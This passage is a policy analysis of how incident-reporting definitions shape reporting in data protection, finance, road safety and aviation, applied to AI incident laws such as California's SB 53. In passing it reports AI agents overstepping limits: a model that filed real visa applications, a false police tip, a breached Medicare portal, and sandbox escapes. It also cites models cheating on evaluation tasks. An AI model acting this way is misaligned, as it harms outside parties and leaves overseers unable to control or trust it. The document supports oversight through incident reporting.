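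One possible reason is that Dutch organizations are used to reporting breaches. They have had to do so since January 2016, more than two years before the GDPR applied, according to *Dutch DPA publishes 2018 report on data breach statistics* (2019). High fines are a less convincing explanation, at least for Denmark, which has the third-highest rate in the survey, because its authority can only recommend fines to the courts.

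The consequences of reporting may matter more. The previous edition, DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2025), suggested that notifications had levelled off because organizations feared the investigations, fines and compensation claims that could follow. These are part of K in the cost model, and they can exceed the penalty for not reporting. The GDPR caps the fine for failing to notify at €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the cap for violating its basic principle of keeping data secure is twice as high. In October 2025 the UK regulator fined the outsourcing company Capita £14 million for security failings related to a breach in 2023.

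The cause of the latest rise is unclear too. DLA Piper's 2026 survey attributes it to more cyberattacks in a highlighted passage, but its main text calls the cause unclear and also mentions media coverage and new incident-reporting laws. Attacks alone don't easily explain why notifications rose by a third in Poland and hardly at all in Spain or Italy. The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, expects AI to increase the risk, judging by the title of the main theme in its *Datalekkenrapportage 2025* (2026). The number of attacks may well keep changing, then, while the definition stays the same.

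Because the legal wording is the same throughout this comparison, it is good evidence that other factors can change the number of reports more than tenfold, but it can't show how much each one contributes. The AI Act's duty to report incidents involving high-risk systems will also rely on national authorities, so a high count in one country might reflect reporting habits there more than the safety of its AI systems.

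### The proposal to raise the EU threshold

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to narrow the duty in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Organizations would have to notify the authority only of a breach "likely to result in a high risk" to people, and they would have 96 hours instead of 72, according to LexBlog (2025).

Besides adding the word "high", the proposal would change what an organization must do when it can't tell how dangerous a breach is. Under the present text, it has to report the breach unless it can say that a risk is unlikely. Under the proposal, it would have to report only if it could say that a high risk is likely, so an organization that was unsure could stay silent.

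Suppose 100 breaches occur, of which 20 are clearly harmless, 10 are clearly dangerous and 70 are uncertain, and 15 of the uncertain ones turn out to be dangerous. If everyone follows the law, the present wording produces 80 reports, which include all 25 dangerous breaches, so precision is 31% and recall is 100%. The proposed wording produces 10 reports, all on dangerous breaches, but recall falls to 40%.

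The new threshold would match the one at which the GDPR already requires organizations to tell the people affected. At present, an organization can report a borderline breach to the authority without telling its customers, and the authority can order it to tell them if the authority considers the risk high. With a single threshold, classifying a breach as high-risk would usually mean notifying both. If a report to the authority costs €20,000 and notifying customers costs another €500,000, that classification would cost the organization €520,000 instead of €20,000. With a fine of €10 million and a 30% chance of discovery, the cut-off for reporting would rise from 0.7% to 17%. Organizations would have more reason to classify doubtful breaches as less than high-risk, and the authority would no longer routinely see those breaches and correct misclassifications.

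Nevertheless, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline in a joint opinion (EDPB and EDPS (2026)). They expect the changes to significantly reduce the burden on organizations without weakening protection for people's data. This is good evidence that the authorities find many current reports of little use, though the prediction about protection is untested.

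The version that EU governments discussed in June 2026 contains some safeguards. Under the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), organizations would still have to document every breach, regardless of risk, so an inspector could later check their decisions not to report. The draft also provides for two common lists of circumstances, one where a high risk is likely and one where it is not. The Commission had proposed only the first. The second would do more to reduce defensive reporting, because organizations could use it to identify breaches they don't have to report. Officials would review the first list at least every three years, but new kinds of attack could appear between reviews.

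The longer deadline will probably matter less. Tim Hickman of the law firm White & Case (2026) expects it to make very little difference to most companies, since first reports would still be brief and the details would follow later.

None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Parliament is expected to agree its own position in February 2027, and the two can negotiate only after that, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The existing duties continue to apply until the EU adopts a final text, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026).

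Duplicate reports could also remain a problem. The Commission wanted a single EU portal through which a company could report once under several laws. The Council prefers an entry point in each member state (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The Council would also add an EU-level information point and rules for incidents that cross borders (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). The EDPB has adopted a common notification template, which still has to be implemented.

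If the threshold, the deadline and the form all change together, authorities won't be able to tell how much of a later fall in reports is due to the threshold. They could estimate the threshold's effect beforehand by checking how many of a random sample of current notifications would meet the high-risk test. They could also follow up those that wouldn't, to see how many turned out to be serious.

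### Access, acquisition and harm in US state laws

California passed the first US state breach notification law in 2002, and by 2018 every state had one. California's law requires a company to notify people if an unauthorized person has acquired their unencrypted data, or if the company reasonably believes that one has. It makes no general exception for breaches that seem harmless.

Florida's law covers unauthorized access, whether or not the intruder took anything. But a company doesn't have to tell the people affected if it investigates, consults law enforcement and reasonably concludes that identity theft or other financial harm is unlikely. It must put that conclusion in writing, keep it for five years and send it to the state within 30 days. Florida officials can therefore review decisions not to notify, which SB 53 doesn't let California officials do for AI incidents.

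The difference between access and acquisition matters most when a company has poor records. An intruder may open a database and leave no sign of whether they copied it. A company that must notify only after acquisition can then argue that it has no evidence of copying, and worse logs make that easier to argue. New York widened its definition in 2019 to cover access as well as acquisition, while the EU is now considering a narrower definition.

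The ChoicePoint breach, an early case, gives an unusually clear view of what a notification law adds. In autumn 2004 the data broker discovered that criminals had posed as legitimate customers to buy personal records. In February 2005 it notified about 35,000 people in California, then the only state with a notification law in force. It notified about 110,000 people elsewhere after officials and the public objected. The company, the crime and the date were the same, so the law best explains why Californians heard first. The later notices show that publicity can produce much the same result without a legal duty. However, the case doesn't show how the breadth of a legal definition affects reporting, because it only compares having a law with having none.

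The effects of broad and narrow state laws are harder to compare because companies often have customers in many states. A company that must notify Californians about a breach may find it easier to send everyone the same letter than to apply dozens of state tests, much as drug sponsors send one country's report to every regulator. Notices sent to residents of a state with a harm exemption may then be weak evidence of the exemption's effect.

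The best-known study of these laws is *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011). It used differences in when states adopted their laws to help separate the laws' effect from nationwide trends in crime. The laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. This suggests that notices help, but the figure is an average across laws with different definitions, so lawmakers can't use it to decide whether to add a harm exemption.

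Evidence on how often breaches cause harm somewhat supports an exemption. In *Personal Information*, the US Government Accountability Office (2007) examined the 24 largest breaches reported in the media between January 2000 and June 2005. It found evidence that three led to fraud on existing accounts and one led to new fraudulent accounts. It found no clear evidence that 18 others led to identity theft, and it had too little information about the remaining two. If only breaches that lead to fraud warrant a notice, notices about all 24 would have had a precision of about 17%.

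The true figure could be higher, because victims of identity theft rarely know where the thief obtained their data. A company that has just discovered a breach knows even less. If the law had required notice only after confirmed harm, most of the victims in those four cases would not have received a warning in time to protect themselves. A rule that required notice of stolen model weights only after confirmed harm would have the same problem.

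### Notification fatigue

The main argument for harm exemptions is *notification fatigue*, the idea that people who receive too many notices stop reading them. In Spain, which uses the EU's higher threshold, organizations sent more than 200 million messages in 2025 to people affected by high-risk breaches, according to apd.cat, or about four for every resident. A high threshold doesn't by itself keep the number of notices small, because a single breach at a large company can produce millions of them.

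It is less certain whether people ignore breach notices. *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016), a survey of American adults by the research organization RAND, found that about a quarter recalled receiving a breach notice in the previous year. Of the people who had received notices, 62% accepted offers of free credit monitoring, which suggests that many recipients do pay attention. But people who throw such letters away unopened won't remember them in a survey, so the result probably overstates how many recipients respond. Also, 44% already knew about the breach before the company told them.

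In *"Now I'm a bit angry"*, Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2021) looked up breaches that had exposed their participants' email addresses, so they didn't have to rely on participants' memories. Participants had been unaware of 74% of the breaches they were shown. They may have ignored notices out of fatigue, but many may never have received one. Fatigue would be a reason to require fewer notices, while a lack of notices would be a reason to require more.

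Neither study compares people who receive many notices with similar people who receive few, which would be the most direct test. The analogy with AI incident reports is also limited because the officials who receive those reports read them as part of their job. A survey of consumers can't show how often officials would miss an important report among trivial ones.

### Material incidents under US securities law

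In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a rule that requires listed companies to disclose material cyber incidents in a public filing. Information is *material* if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The standard is vague, though decades of court decisions have given lawyers some guidance. A company must file within four business days of deciding that an incident is material, and it must make that decision without unreasonable delay.

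Some early filings under Item 1.05, the heading the SEC created for material incidents, concerned incidents that the companies had not found material. In January 2024 Microsoft reported that state-backed hackers had read the emails of senior staff. It said the attack had not materially affected its operations and that it had not yet determined whether the attack was reasonably likely to materially affect its finances. Hewlett Packard Enterprise made a similar filing days later.

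Companies may have made these filings to protect themselves. News of a large breach often comes out anyway, so a voluntary filing adds little publicity, and the SEC or shareholders may sue a company that waits too long. Criminals can add to the pressure to disclose. In November 2023, before the new duty took effect, a ransomware group complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had not disclosed the group's attack on it.

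On 21 May 2024, Erik Gerding, who ran the SEC division that oversees company disclosures, asked companies to use Item 1.05 only for incidents they had found to be material. He encouraged them to report others under a different heading, such as Item 8.01, which covers other events. He was concerned that investors would otherwise confuse the two kinds of incident. He said he did not want to discourage voluntary disclosure.

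Companies later moved many of these disclosures to Item 8.01, and filings under Item 1.05 became less common. Suppose companies would have made 20 filings under Item 1.05, 4 of them about material incidents. If the other 16 move to Item 8.01, precision under Item 1.05 rises from 20% to 100%, and investors lose no information. The total number of filings is therefore a better sign of recall than the number under one item. However, the benefit depends on companies labeling incidents honestly, because a company could also use Item 8.01 to play down a material incident.

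The SEC statement comes closest of these cases to isolating the effect of a change in instructions, because neither the legal definition nor the maximum penalties changed that day. But other events could also explain a difference between filings before and after it. Smaller companies became subject to the duty on 15 June 2024, less than four weeks later. In October 2024 the SEC fined four technology companies, including Unisys, which paid $4 million, for misleading disclosures about earlier hacks. The number of filings is also small enough that one attack on a widely used supplier could change it noticeably.

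In May 2025 five US banking associations asked the SEC to withdraw this disclosure requirement, partly because early public disclosure can interfere with the response to an attack and confuse investors. This objection applies less to SB 53, which exempts incident reports from public-records law. A company that refuses to make a vague public filing might still send a confidential report under the same definition.

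### The UK's high thresholds

The UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 apply to operators of essential services, such as water, energy, transport and healthcare, and to some digital companies. An operator must report an incident that has had a significant impact on the continuity of its service. To judge the impact, it must consider how many users the incident affected, how long it lasted and how large an area it covered. If a hacker spends months inside a power company's network without interrupting the supply, the company does not have to report it under this test.

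Online marketplaces, search engines and cloud services in the UK had to report incidents that exceeded numerical thresholds inherited from the EU. An outage was reportable if users lost more than 5 million hours of service in total, and a breach of data security if it affected more than 100,000 users. These thresholds were clear, but they left a scope gap in the UK because lawmakers had chosen them for a market of hundreds of millions of people. In 2022 the UK regulator lowered them to 750,000 hours and 15,000 users. An outage affecting a million people previously had to last more than five hours to be reportable, but now has to last only 45 minutes.

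Experience in the water industry shows how little a continuity test can reveal about attacks. The news site The Record reported in November 2025 that the Drinking Water Inspectorate had received 15 reports from suppliers since the start of 2024. Ten concerned operational problems unrelated to cyberattacks. The other five concerned cyberattacks on systems outside the scope of the regulations, which suppliers had reported voluntarily. The mandatory duty had therefore produced no reports of cyberattacks in nearly two years.

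UK organizations filed about 10,600 notifications under data protection law in the latest year that DLA Piper covered. The network rules have the same 72-hour deadline, but the definitions don't explain the whole difference in notifications, because data protection law applies to almost every organization in the country and the network rules apply to a small number of large operators. Most data breaches also don't involve water or power infrastructure.

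The government reviewed the network rules in 2020 and 2022. In 2022 it proposed extending the duty to significant incidents that had not interrupted a service, because regulators were not hearing about them. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which it introduced in November 2025, does this by covering events capable of having an adverse effect as well as those that have already had one. The Bill requires companies to send a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, and to also inform the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyberattacks.

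The Bill moves the UK from a harm-based definition towards a risk-based one, a change that supporters of wider AI reporting want US states to make. But it also extends the rules to data centers and companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and links maximum fines to turnover. A rise in total reports could come from any of these changes, or from more attacks. Regulators could learn more about the effect of the new definition by counting reports from operators that the old rules already covered, and checking how many concern intrusions that never interrupted a service.

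## Definitions that reduce both errors

The UK Bill should bring regulators more reports of dangerous intrusions, but a wider reporting duty usually also brings more trivial reports. To reduce both errors, a definition has to settle doubtful cases in advance, or make important events easier to report without overwhelming the authority with minor ones. Regulators in public health, finance, road safety and aviation have tried several ways to do this.

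### Events that are always reportable

The International Health Regulations of 2005 combine a list of diseases with a four-question test. A country must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of even one case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza within 24 hours of assessing it. For other outbreaks, including those with an unknown cause, officials ask whether the effect on public health is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether there is a significant risk that it will spread abroad, and whether it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the country must notify the WHO.

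A list like this reduces under-reporting because nobody has to wait for an epidemic before reporting. It also reduces defensive reporting, since a laboratory can usually determine whether a patient has smallpox. In the cost model, s is close to 1 for a listed disease. The four questions require more judgment, but they cover diseases that nobody had thought of when the WHO's members agreed on the list.

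Theft of model weights would suit an AI list well because engineers can often establish it from access logs. Arnold and Llerena want both theft and loss of control to be reportable even if they cause no harm, but admit that "loss of control" and "deception" are hard to prove. They would let either one trigger a report without making either one necessary. Their wider criterion covers information that is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. This could include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security.

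This criterion describes well what is worth knowing, but it would make a poor incident definition because a company would have to guess what officials already understood, which is harder than judging whether somebody was hurt. It would work better as an instruction to an agency drawing up a list.

In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary guidance with a definition that is easier to apply. As *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes it, a *control incident* occurs when an AI agent does something significant that nobody told it to do, and in doing so undermines the rules or safeguards meant to keep it within its task or under human supervision. The event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, but not if the primary cause was an attacker directing the agent.

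For example, Anthropic told one of its models to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load. The model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. Nobody was hurt, so the harm-based parts of SB 53's definition would not apply, but Hoefer thinks the episode looks a lot like a control incident. The word "significant" is still open to dispute, because an agent that saves a file in the wrong folder has also done something uninstructed. Examples of what does and does not qualify would help companies more than adding another adjective to the definition.

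A list also doesn't reduce the harm that reporting can bring to the reporter. When South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021, many countries restricted flights from the region within days. The WHO cannot fine a country for staying silent, so its members' incentives depend mostly on K, the harm they expect from reporting. An AI developer that expected a report to halt its training runs would face a similar disincentive, however clear the list was.

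### Measurable thresholds and grouped incidents

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, combines several thresholds. Firms must report a technology incident if it affects a critical service and crosses the thresholds for at least two of six criteria: clients and transactions, reputation, duration, geographical spread, data losses and cost. Malicious access to a firm's systems that may lead to data losses is enough without a second criterion. The thresholds Gomez and colleagues list include 10% of users and effects in two or more member states.

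Requiring an event to meet two criteria is a compromise between the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, where meeting any one criterion is enough, and California's deception provision, where every element must be met. Suppose a definition has four criteria and an event is equally likely to meet each one, independently of the others. The table shows s, the chance that the event is reportable.

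| Chance of meeting each criterion | All four required | Any one enough | Any two enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 34% | 5% |
| 40% | 3% | 87% | 52% |
| 80% | 41% | 99.8% | 97% |

In the cost model's first example, the cut-off for s was 7% for a cheap report and 67% for an expensive one. Companies with cheap reports send in the weak cases in the first row if any one criterion is enough, and companies with expensive reports withhold the strong cases in the last row if all four are required. Requiring two criteria avoids both mistakes. The improvement would be smaller in practice because real criteria are not independent. For example, a long outage also tends to affect more clients.

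Firms can avoid a numerical threshold by staying just under it. A bank that must report losses above €100,000 has a reason to estimate a loss at €95,000, though under DORA that estimate matters only if the incident crosses exactly one other threshold. There are also no agreed quantities to measure for AI incidents. Plausible ones include the number of outside organizations affected, the number of people exposed, and the number of days before the developer noticed.

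DORA also requires most firms to report recurring incidents as one major incident if at least two occur within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria. This prevents a company from splitting an episode into pieces too small to report. It also reduces duplicates, since a biased recruitment system used by 200 employers would produce one report instead of 200. However, somebody has to identify the root cause, and a developer could call two escapes unrelated because the agents had different tasks.

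### The US order on automated-vehicle crashes

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered car makers and operators of automated vehicles to report certain crashes if the automated system had been in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so they did not have to decide whether the software was to blame. By contrast, a sponsor testing a drug must judge whether the drug caused an illness, and a provider under Article 73 of the AI Act must judge whether its system probably caused the harm.

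The order covered both driver-assistance systems, which a human must supervise, and automated driving systems, which can drive without one. A company had one day to report any crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. The company had to update the report after ten days. Operators of automated driving systems also had to report lesser crashes once a month.

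By mid-May 2022, companies had reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving. In 108 of the 130, nobody was reported hurt, so a threshold that required an injury would have removed 83% of the reports on automated driving. Some of those 108 crashes were minor bumps, but others were events that engineers can learn from before somebody is injured.

NHTSA narrowed the order in an amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025. Companies had five days instead of one to report serious crashes. A crash involving a driver-assistance system was no longer reportable just because a vehicle was towed, and operators did not have to report a minor crash of an automated driving system if the damage was not expected to exceed $1,000.

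These changes remove reports even if the roads stay just as dangerous, so a fall in the totals after June 2025 would not show that the technology had improved. A rise would also be hard to interpret, because robotaxi fleets were growing at the same time. The best way to measure the effect is to apply the 2025 thresholds to older crashes. NHTSA publishes individual reports with details on injuries, airbags and tows, so researchers can count the earlier reports that the amendment would have excluded and check whether any contained a useful warning. They will not be able to do the same with California's anonymized summaries.

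Some reporting problems remained even with clear thresholds. Companies whose cars send them data learn of more crashes than companies that rely on complaints, so the companies that monitor most closely can look the most dangerous. In August 2025 NHTSA began examining why Tesla had reported some crashes months late. Cruise, a robotaxi company, reported a 2023 crash in San Francisco but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. No incident definition could have prevented that omission, because the crash was plainly reportable and Cruise had reported it.

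An AI law could copy the 30-second rule by requiring developers to report any unauthorized entry into an outside computer system that happened while one of their agents was operating there. The cause could be determined later.

### A short notice followed by a fuller report

A company that must fully explain an incident in a single report has a reason to wait until it understands what happened. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics portal, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its investigation.

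DORA requires financial firms to report major incidents in stages. The first notice is due within four hours of the firm classifying an incident as major, and normally no later than 24 hours after the firm learns of it. A fuller report follows within 72 hours of that notice, and a final one about a month later. A firm that classifies an incident late still has four hours from that point, which leaves some room for delay, but it cannot withhold notice because its investigation is unfinished. If the first notice turns out to be mistaken, the firm can reclassify the incident as minor.

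Arnold and Llerena propose something similar for cases in which rapid reporting would interfere with the response to an incident. The company would send a simple notice first, then a thorough report once it had resolved the incident or when officials asked for one. The short report that SB 53 already requires, with the four items Counsel Stack lists, would work as the first notice, but the Act doesn't require a thorough report afterward.

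Staged reports reduce K for doubtful events. Suppose a notice costs $5,000, a full report costs another $150,000, the fine is $1 million, and the chance of discovery is 30%. If every notice requires a full report, K is $155,000 and the company reports when s is above 52%. If officials request the full report after one notice in ten, the average K is $20,000 and the cut-off is 7%. Recall improves, but the number of surplus notices rises, which is tolerable only because each one is short and officials can close it quickly.

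The experts whom Governor Newsom consulted would cut California's reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). If the definition is vague, a shorter deadline could increase defensive reporting, because lawyers would have less time to rule an event out. This is another reason to pair the shorter deadline with a notice that companies can withdraw.

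Reporting deadlines don't help with events that a company hasn't noticed. Hoefer describes how an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police learned of it in early October. Most of the delay came before detection, when a reporting duty that starts at discovery would not yet have applied. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends specifying what data developers must preserve and requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer, both of which could help.

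### Summaries for minor events and near misses

Many events are worth knowing about in aggregate but not individually. NHTSA handled minor crashes this way, through monthly reports. Arnold and Llerena want periodic reports for AI too. They cite an argument by METR and other evaluation organizations that regular reports also remove the incentive to rush an assessment just before a model's release.

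Near misses fit this format because there may be many of them. The federal guidance defines a control near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. It sets up channels for companies to share such events with the agencies. GovAI would require companies to report near misses, along with incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.

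Summaries arrive late, though. If an agent probed the edge of its sandbox on 2 January, a quarterly summary might not reach the state until April, and another agent could have escaped by then. A company could also bury a serious event in a long table. The FDA's rule for device makers, which keeps new types of malfunction out of the summaries, would reduce both problems. But the company has to recognize that a failure is new, which is easier for a faulty pump than for an agent that has found another way around a restriction.

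### Abnormal rates of continuing harm

Harm that never stops needs a different trigger, such as the abnormal rise in its rate that Gomez and colleagues propose.

Suppose a chatbot's monitoring software flags an average of 100 conversations a week for a particular kind of psychological harm. If the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, random variation alone will push it above 130 only about once in 11 years. A developer that had to report any week above 130 would therefore rarely send a false alarm. If the true rate rose by half, to 150 a week, the count would exceed 130 in about 94% of weeks, so the authority would soon learn of the increase.

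In this example the developer reports a change that no single conversation would reveal, and sends nothing while the rate is steady, even if that rate is unacceptable. The trigger can also miss a slow rise if the company keeps updating its baseline. Gomez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations that found severe potential for "disempowerment" in fewer than 1 in 1,000, with the share rising between late 2024 and late 2025. Comparison with a baseline fixed in 2024 might reveal such a rise where comparison with one updated each month would not.

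The figures also depend on the detection software. A developer that improved its software might double its flags even though nothing had changed for users, and one that wanted fewer flags could make the software less sensitive. Companies would therefore need shared categories of harm, the starting point Gomez and colleagues propose, and would have to tell the authority when they changed how they measure.

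### Confidentiality and safe harbours

Aviation has done the most to make reports safe to send. Under an EU regulation that has applied since 2015, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others must report listed occurrences, including near collisions that hurt nobody, within 72 hours. Their organization then has 72 hours to inform the authority. If the organization identifies a safety risk, it must send preliminary findings within 30 days and should normally send final ones within three months.

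In return, the regulation protects the people who report. Authorities may use the information only to improve safety. Employers may not punish staff because of a report, and states generally must not bring proceedings over an unintentional breach of the rules if they learned of it only through a report. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk.

This reduces K without lowering the penalty for not reporting, so it improves recall. It probably does less for precision, since reports of safe events are also easy to send. Aviation authorities can manage these reports because their definition is a long, detailed list of occurrences and because they classify reports by risk after they arrive.

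The protection mainly covers individuals, while the AI laws place the reporting duty on companies. The aviation rule would protect an AI engineer who reported a colleague's mistake internally, which would help with incidents that never reach the lawyers. Newsom's experts would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. Neither measure would remove the company's fear of liability. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety researcher.

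GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports. A state could promise not to fine a company for promptly disclosed breaches of the company's own safety framework, but it could not bind federal prosecutors or courts in other states. A complete waiver would also weaken the incentive to follow the framework. A reduced fine, as in Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, would preserve some of that incentive. Victims should still be able to sue over the harm itself, because otherwise a company could use a report to escape responsibility for what its model did.

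Secrecy is the main objection to confidential reporting. Arnold and Llerena want clear protection for trade secrets, but they also note how much outside experts contributed by discussing the Hugging Face breach in public. They criticize state laws that restrict officials from sharing companies' assessments of internal AI use, because the federal government may be better placed to act on those assessments. A workable compromise would keep the first notice confidential but let officials warn anyone in immediate danger. Once the company had fixed the fault, the authority would publish the lessons, though the public would still have to trust its account of what it left out.

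### Power to revise the definition

Any list or number will become outdated, so Arnold and Llerena would give agencies narrow authority to refine the definition. NHTSA amended its crash order three times in four years without asking Congress for a new law, and DORA's thresholds are in a Commission regulation that is easier to change than the Act.

California lawmakers were more cautious, even about the separate question of which companies the law covers. To address opponents' concerns, they removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a developer, according to California Compute's *SB53 APCP Analysis September 2025* (2025). The Department of Technology may instead advise the Legislature on which companies to cover, according to the California Assembly analysis. Changing the four limbs requires a new bill.

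An agency can narrow a definition as easily as it can widen one. NHTSA's 2025 amendment cut paperwork for car makers and the agency's own staff, but it reduced what the public would learn, without a vote. Frequent changes also make counts from different years hard to compare and require companies to retrain staff. A legislature could limit these problems by setting a minimum list of reportable incidents in the statute, letting the agency add to the list or adjust numerical thresholds, and requiring it to publish how many past reports each change would have excluded.

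### Current proposals

Governor Newsom of California signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September, asking officials to recommend changes to the state's AI laws by 16 November. One requested change was to update the definition of a critical safety incident to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The order did not change the definition. The recommendations came out on 18 November, and the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes them as expanded incident reporting, independent testing and emergency shutdown powers. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly with the Legislature on "full incident reporting". Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

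In August, OpenAI asked for SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI would define serious incidents as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

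Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act in Congress in June. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) describes the bill's categories and deadlines. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

| Proposal | Reportable events | Must harm have occurred? | Timing |
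|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and Llerena | At least model theft and loss of control; also events likely to change the understanding of risk | No | Rapid for the most severe; periodic or after the response for many others |
| GovAI | Adds near misses and incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | No | Early reports, encouraged by safe harbours |
| OpenAI | Conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information | No | – |
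| Newsom's order and the recommendations | A range of loss-of-control incidents, including recent ones | No, if the recent ones are to count | 48 hours |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Attempts to evade oversight, bypass safeguards or undermine operator control; unauthorized access to weights; potential weapons, cyber and other public safety threats | Apparently not | Seven days to the Commerce Department, which tells Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours |

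OpenAI's wording is the easiest to apply and the narrowest. It would cover the Hugging Face breach, but not stolen weights, the visa applications, the German wiki or a model that sabotaged its own developer. The wiki's pages were public and contained little confidential information to compromise. But OpenAI's monitoring requirement addresses incidents that companies fail to notice, which a broader definition alone would not.

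Moran's bill, by contrast, could cause over-reporting. If its text is as broad as the published summary, developers could have to report even feeble attempts to bypass a safeguard. METR's finding that models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks suggests that a developer could see thousands of such attempts. To avoid a flood of notices, the bill would need to set a minimum level of seriousness or let developers report small events together.

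Newsom's wording could produce a definition based on the incidents of 2026. Lawmakers may describe only agents that leave a sandbox and break into a company, but the next serious event might involve an agent that never leaves its developer's network. The federal definition of a control incident would cover both.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, set out principles rather than a ready-made definition and argued for an approach it called "trust but verify". The report warned that adverse events are hard to define clearly and that governments may lack the resources to monitor reports, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). Carnegie's November 2026 report, by Ziosi and a dozen co-authors, applies the same approach to SB 53. It says California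 still has to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, so a year of practice has not solved the problem the experts foresaw.

### Burden and capacity

Wider duties may burden small companies most. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, argues that OpenAI's proposals could become a "moat" around established developers, because newer ones would have to pay for staff, monitoring technology and review committees (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). He also accepts that such protections may be necessary.

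Most of this burden comes from monitoring, not reporting. OpenAI says its new safeguards required "substantial engineering work" and delayed research, whereas a first notice takes a few hours. Lawmakers could therefore widen the reporting duty for everyone and require extensive monitoring only from large developers. Small developers would miss more incidents, but they would have to report the ones they found.

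Size is also a poor guide to danger. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) cites a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available AI models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Frontier developers might not see such an attack. The paper also recommends independent incident reporting for open models and agents, which would rely more on reports from victims and researchers than on a company's legal duty to report.

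The authority's capacity is another limit. Suppose ten developers each send 12 urgent notices and four quarterly summaries a year. If a notice takes four hours to read and a summary takes eight, officials need 800 hours, about half of one person's working year, to read them all. If one notice in ten leads to a 200-hour investigation, the investigations take another 2,400 hours. An office with just enough staff to read the reports would therefore be unable to follow up the important ones.

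The people who can investigate a frontier model are also scarce. Among those who worked on Carnegie's report, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena expect authorities to rely partly on outside auditors, and GovAI would require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Either would leave officials with less work, though auditors who depend on AI companies for work may hesitate to criticize them.

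### Five events under four definitions

The designs can be combined in a tiered definition. In the version below, the figures are placeholders that an agency would have to test:

- *Urgent notice within 72 hours:* theft of a frontier model's weights; an agent's unauthorized entry into an outside computer system; or a death or serious injury that relatives, a doctor, a court or the company's own staff have linked to a model in writing.
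- *Threshold report within 15 days:* any other event that, grouped with events from the same root cause, meets two of four criteria. These are more than ten outside sites or organizations, more than 1,000 people, more than seven days before the company noticed, and more than $100,000 in costs to outsiders.
- *Quarterly summary:* smaller control incidents, near misses and abnormal rises in continuing harm.

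A tiered definition designed after the incidents of 2026 would naturally work well for similar events. It would also produce some unnecessary reports, since relatives can be wrong about what caused a death and an agent can enter an outside system by a harmless mistake.

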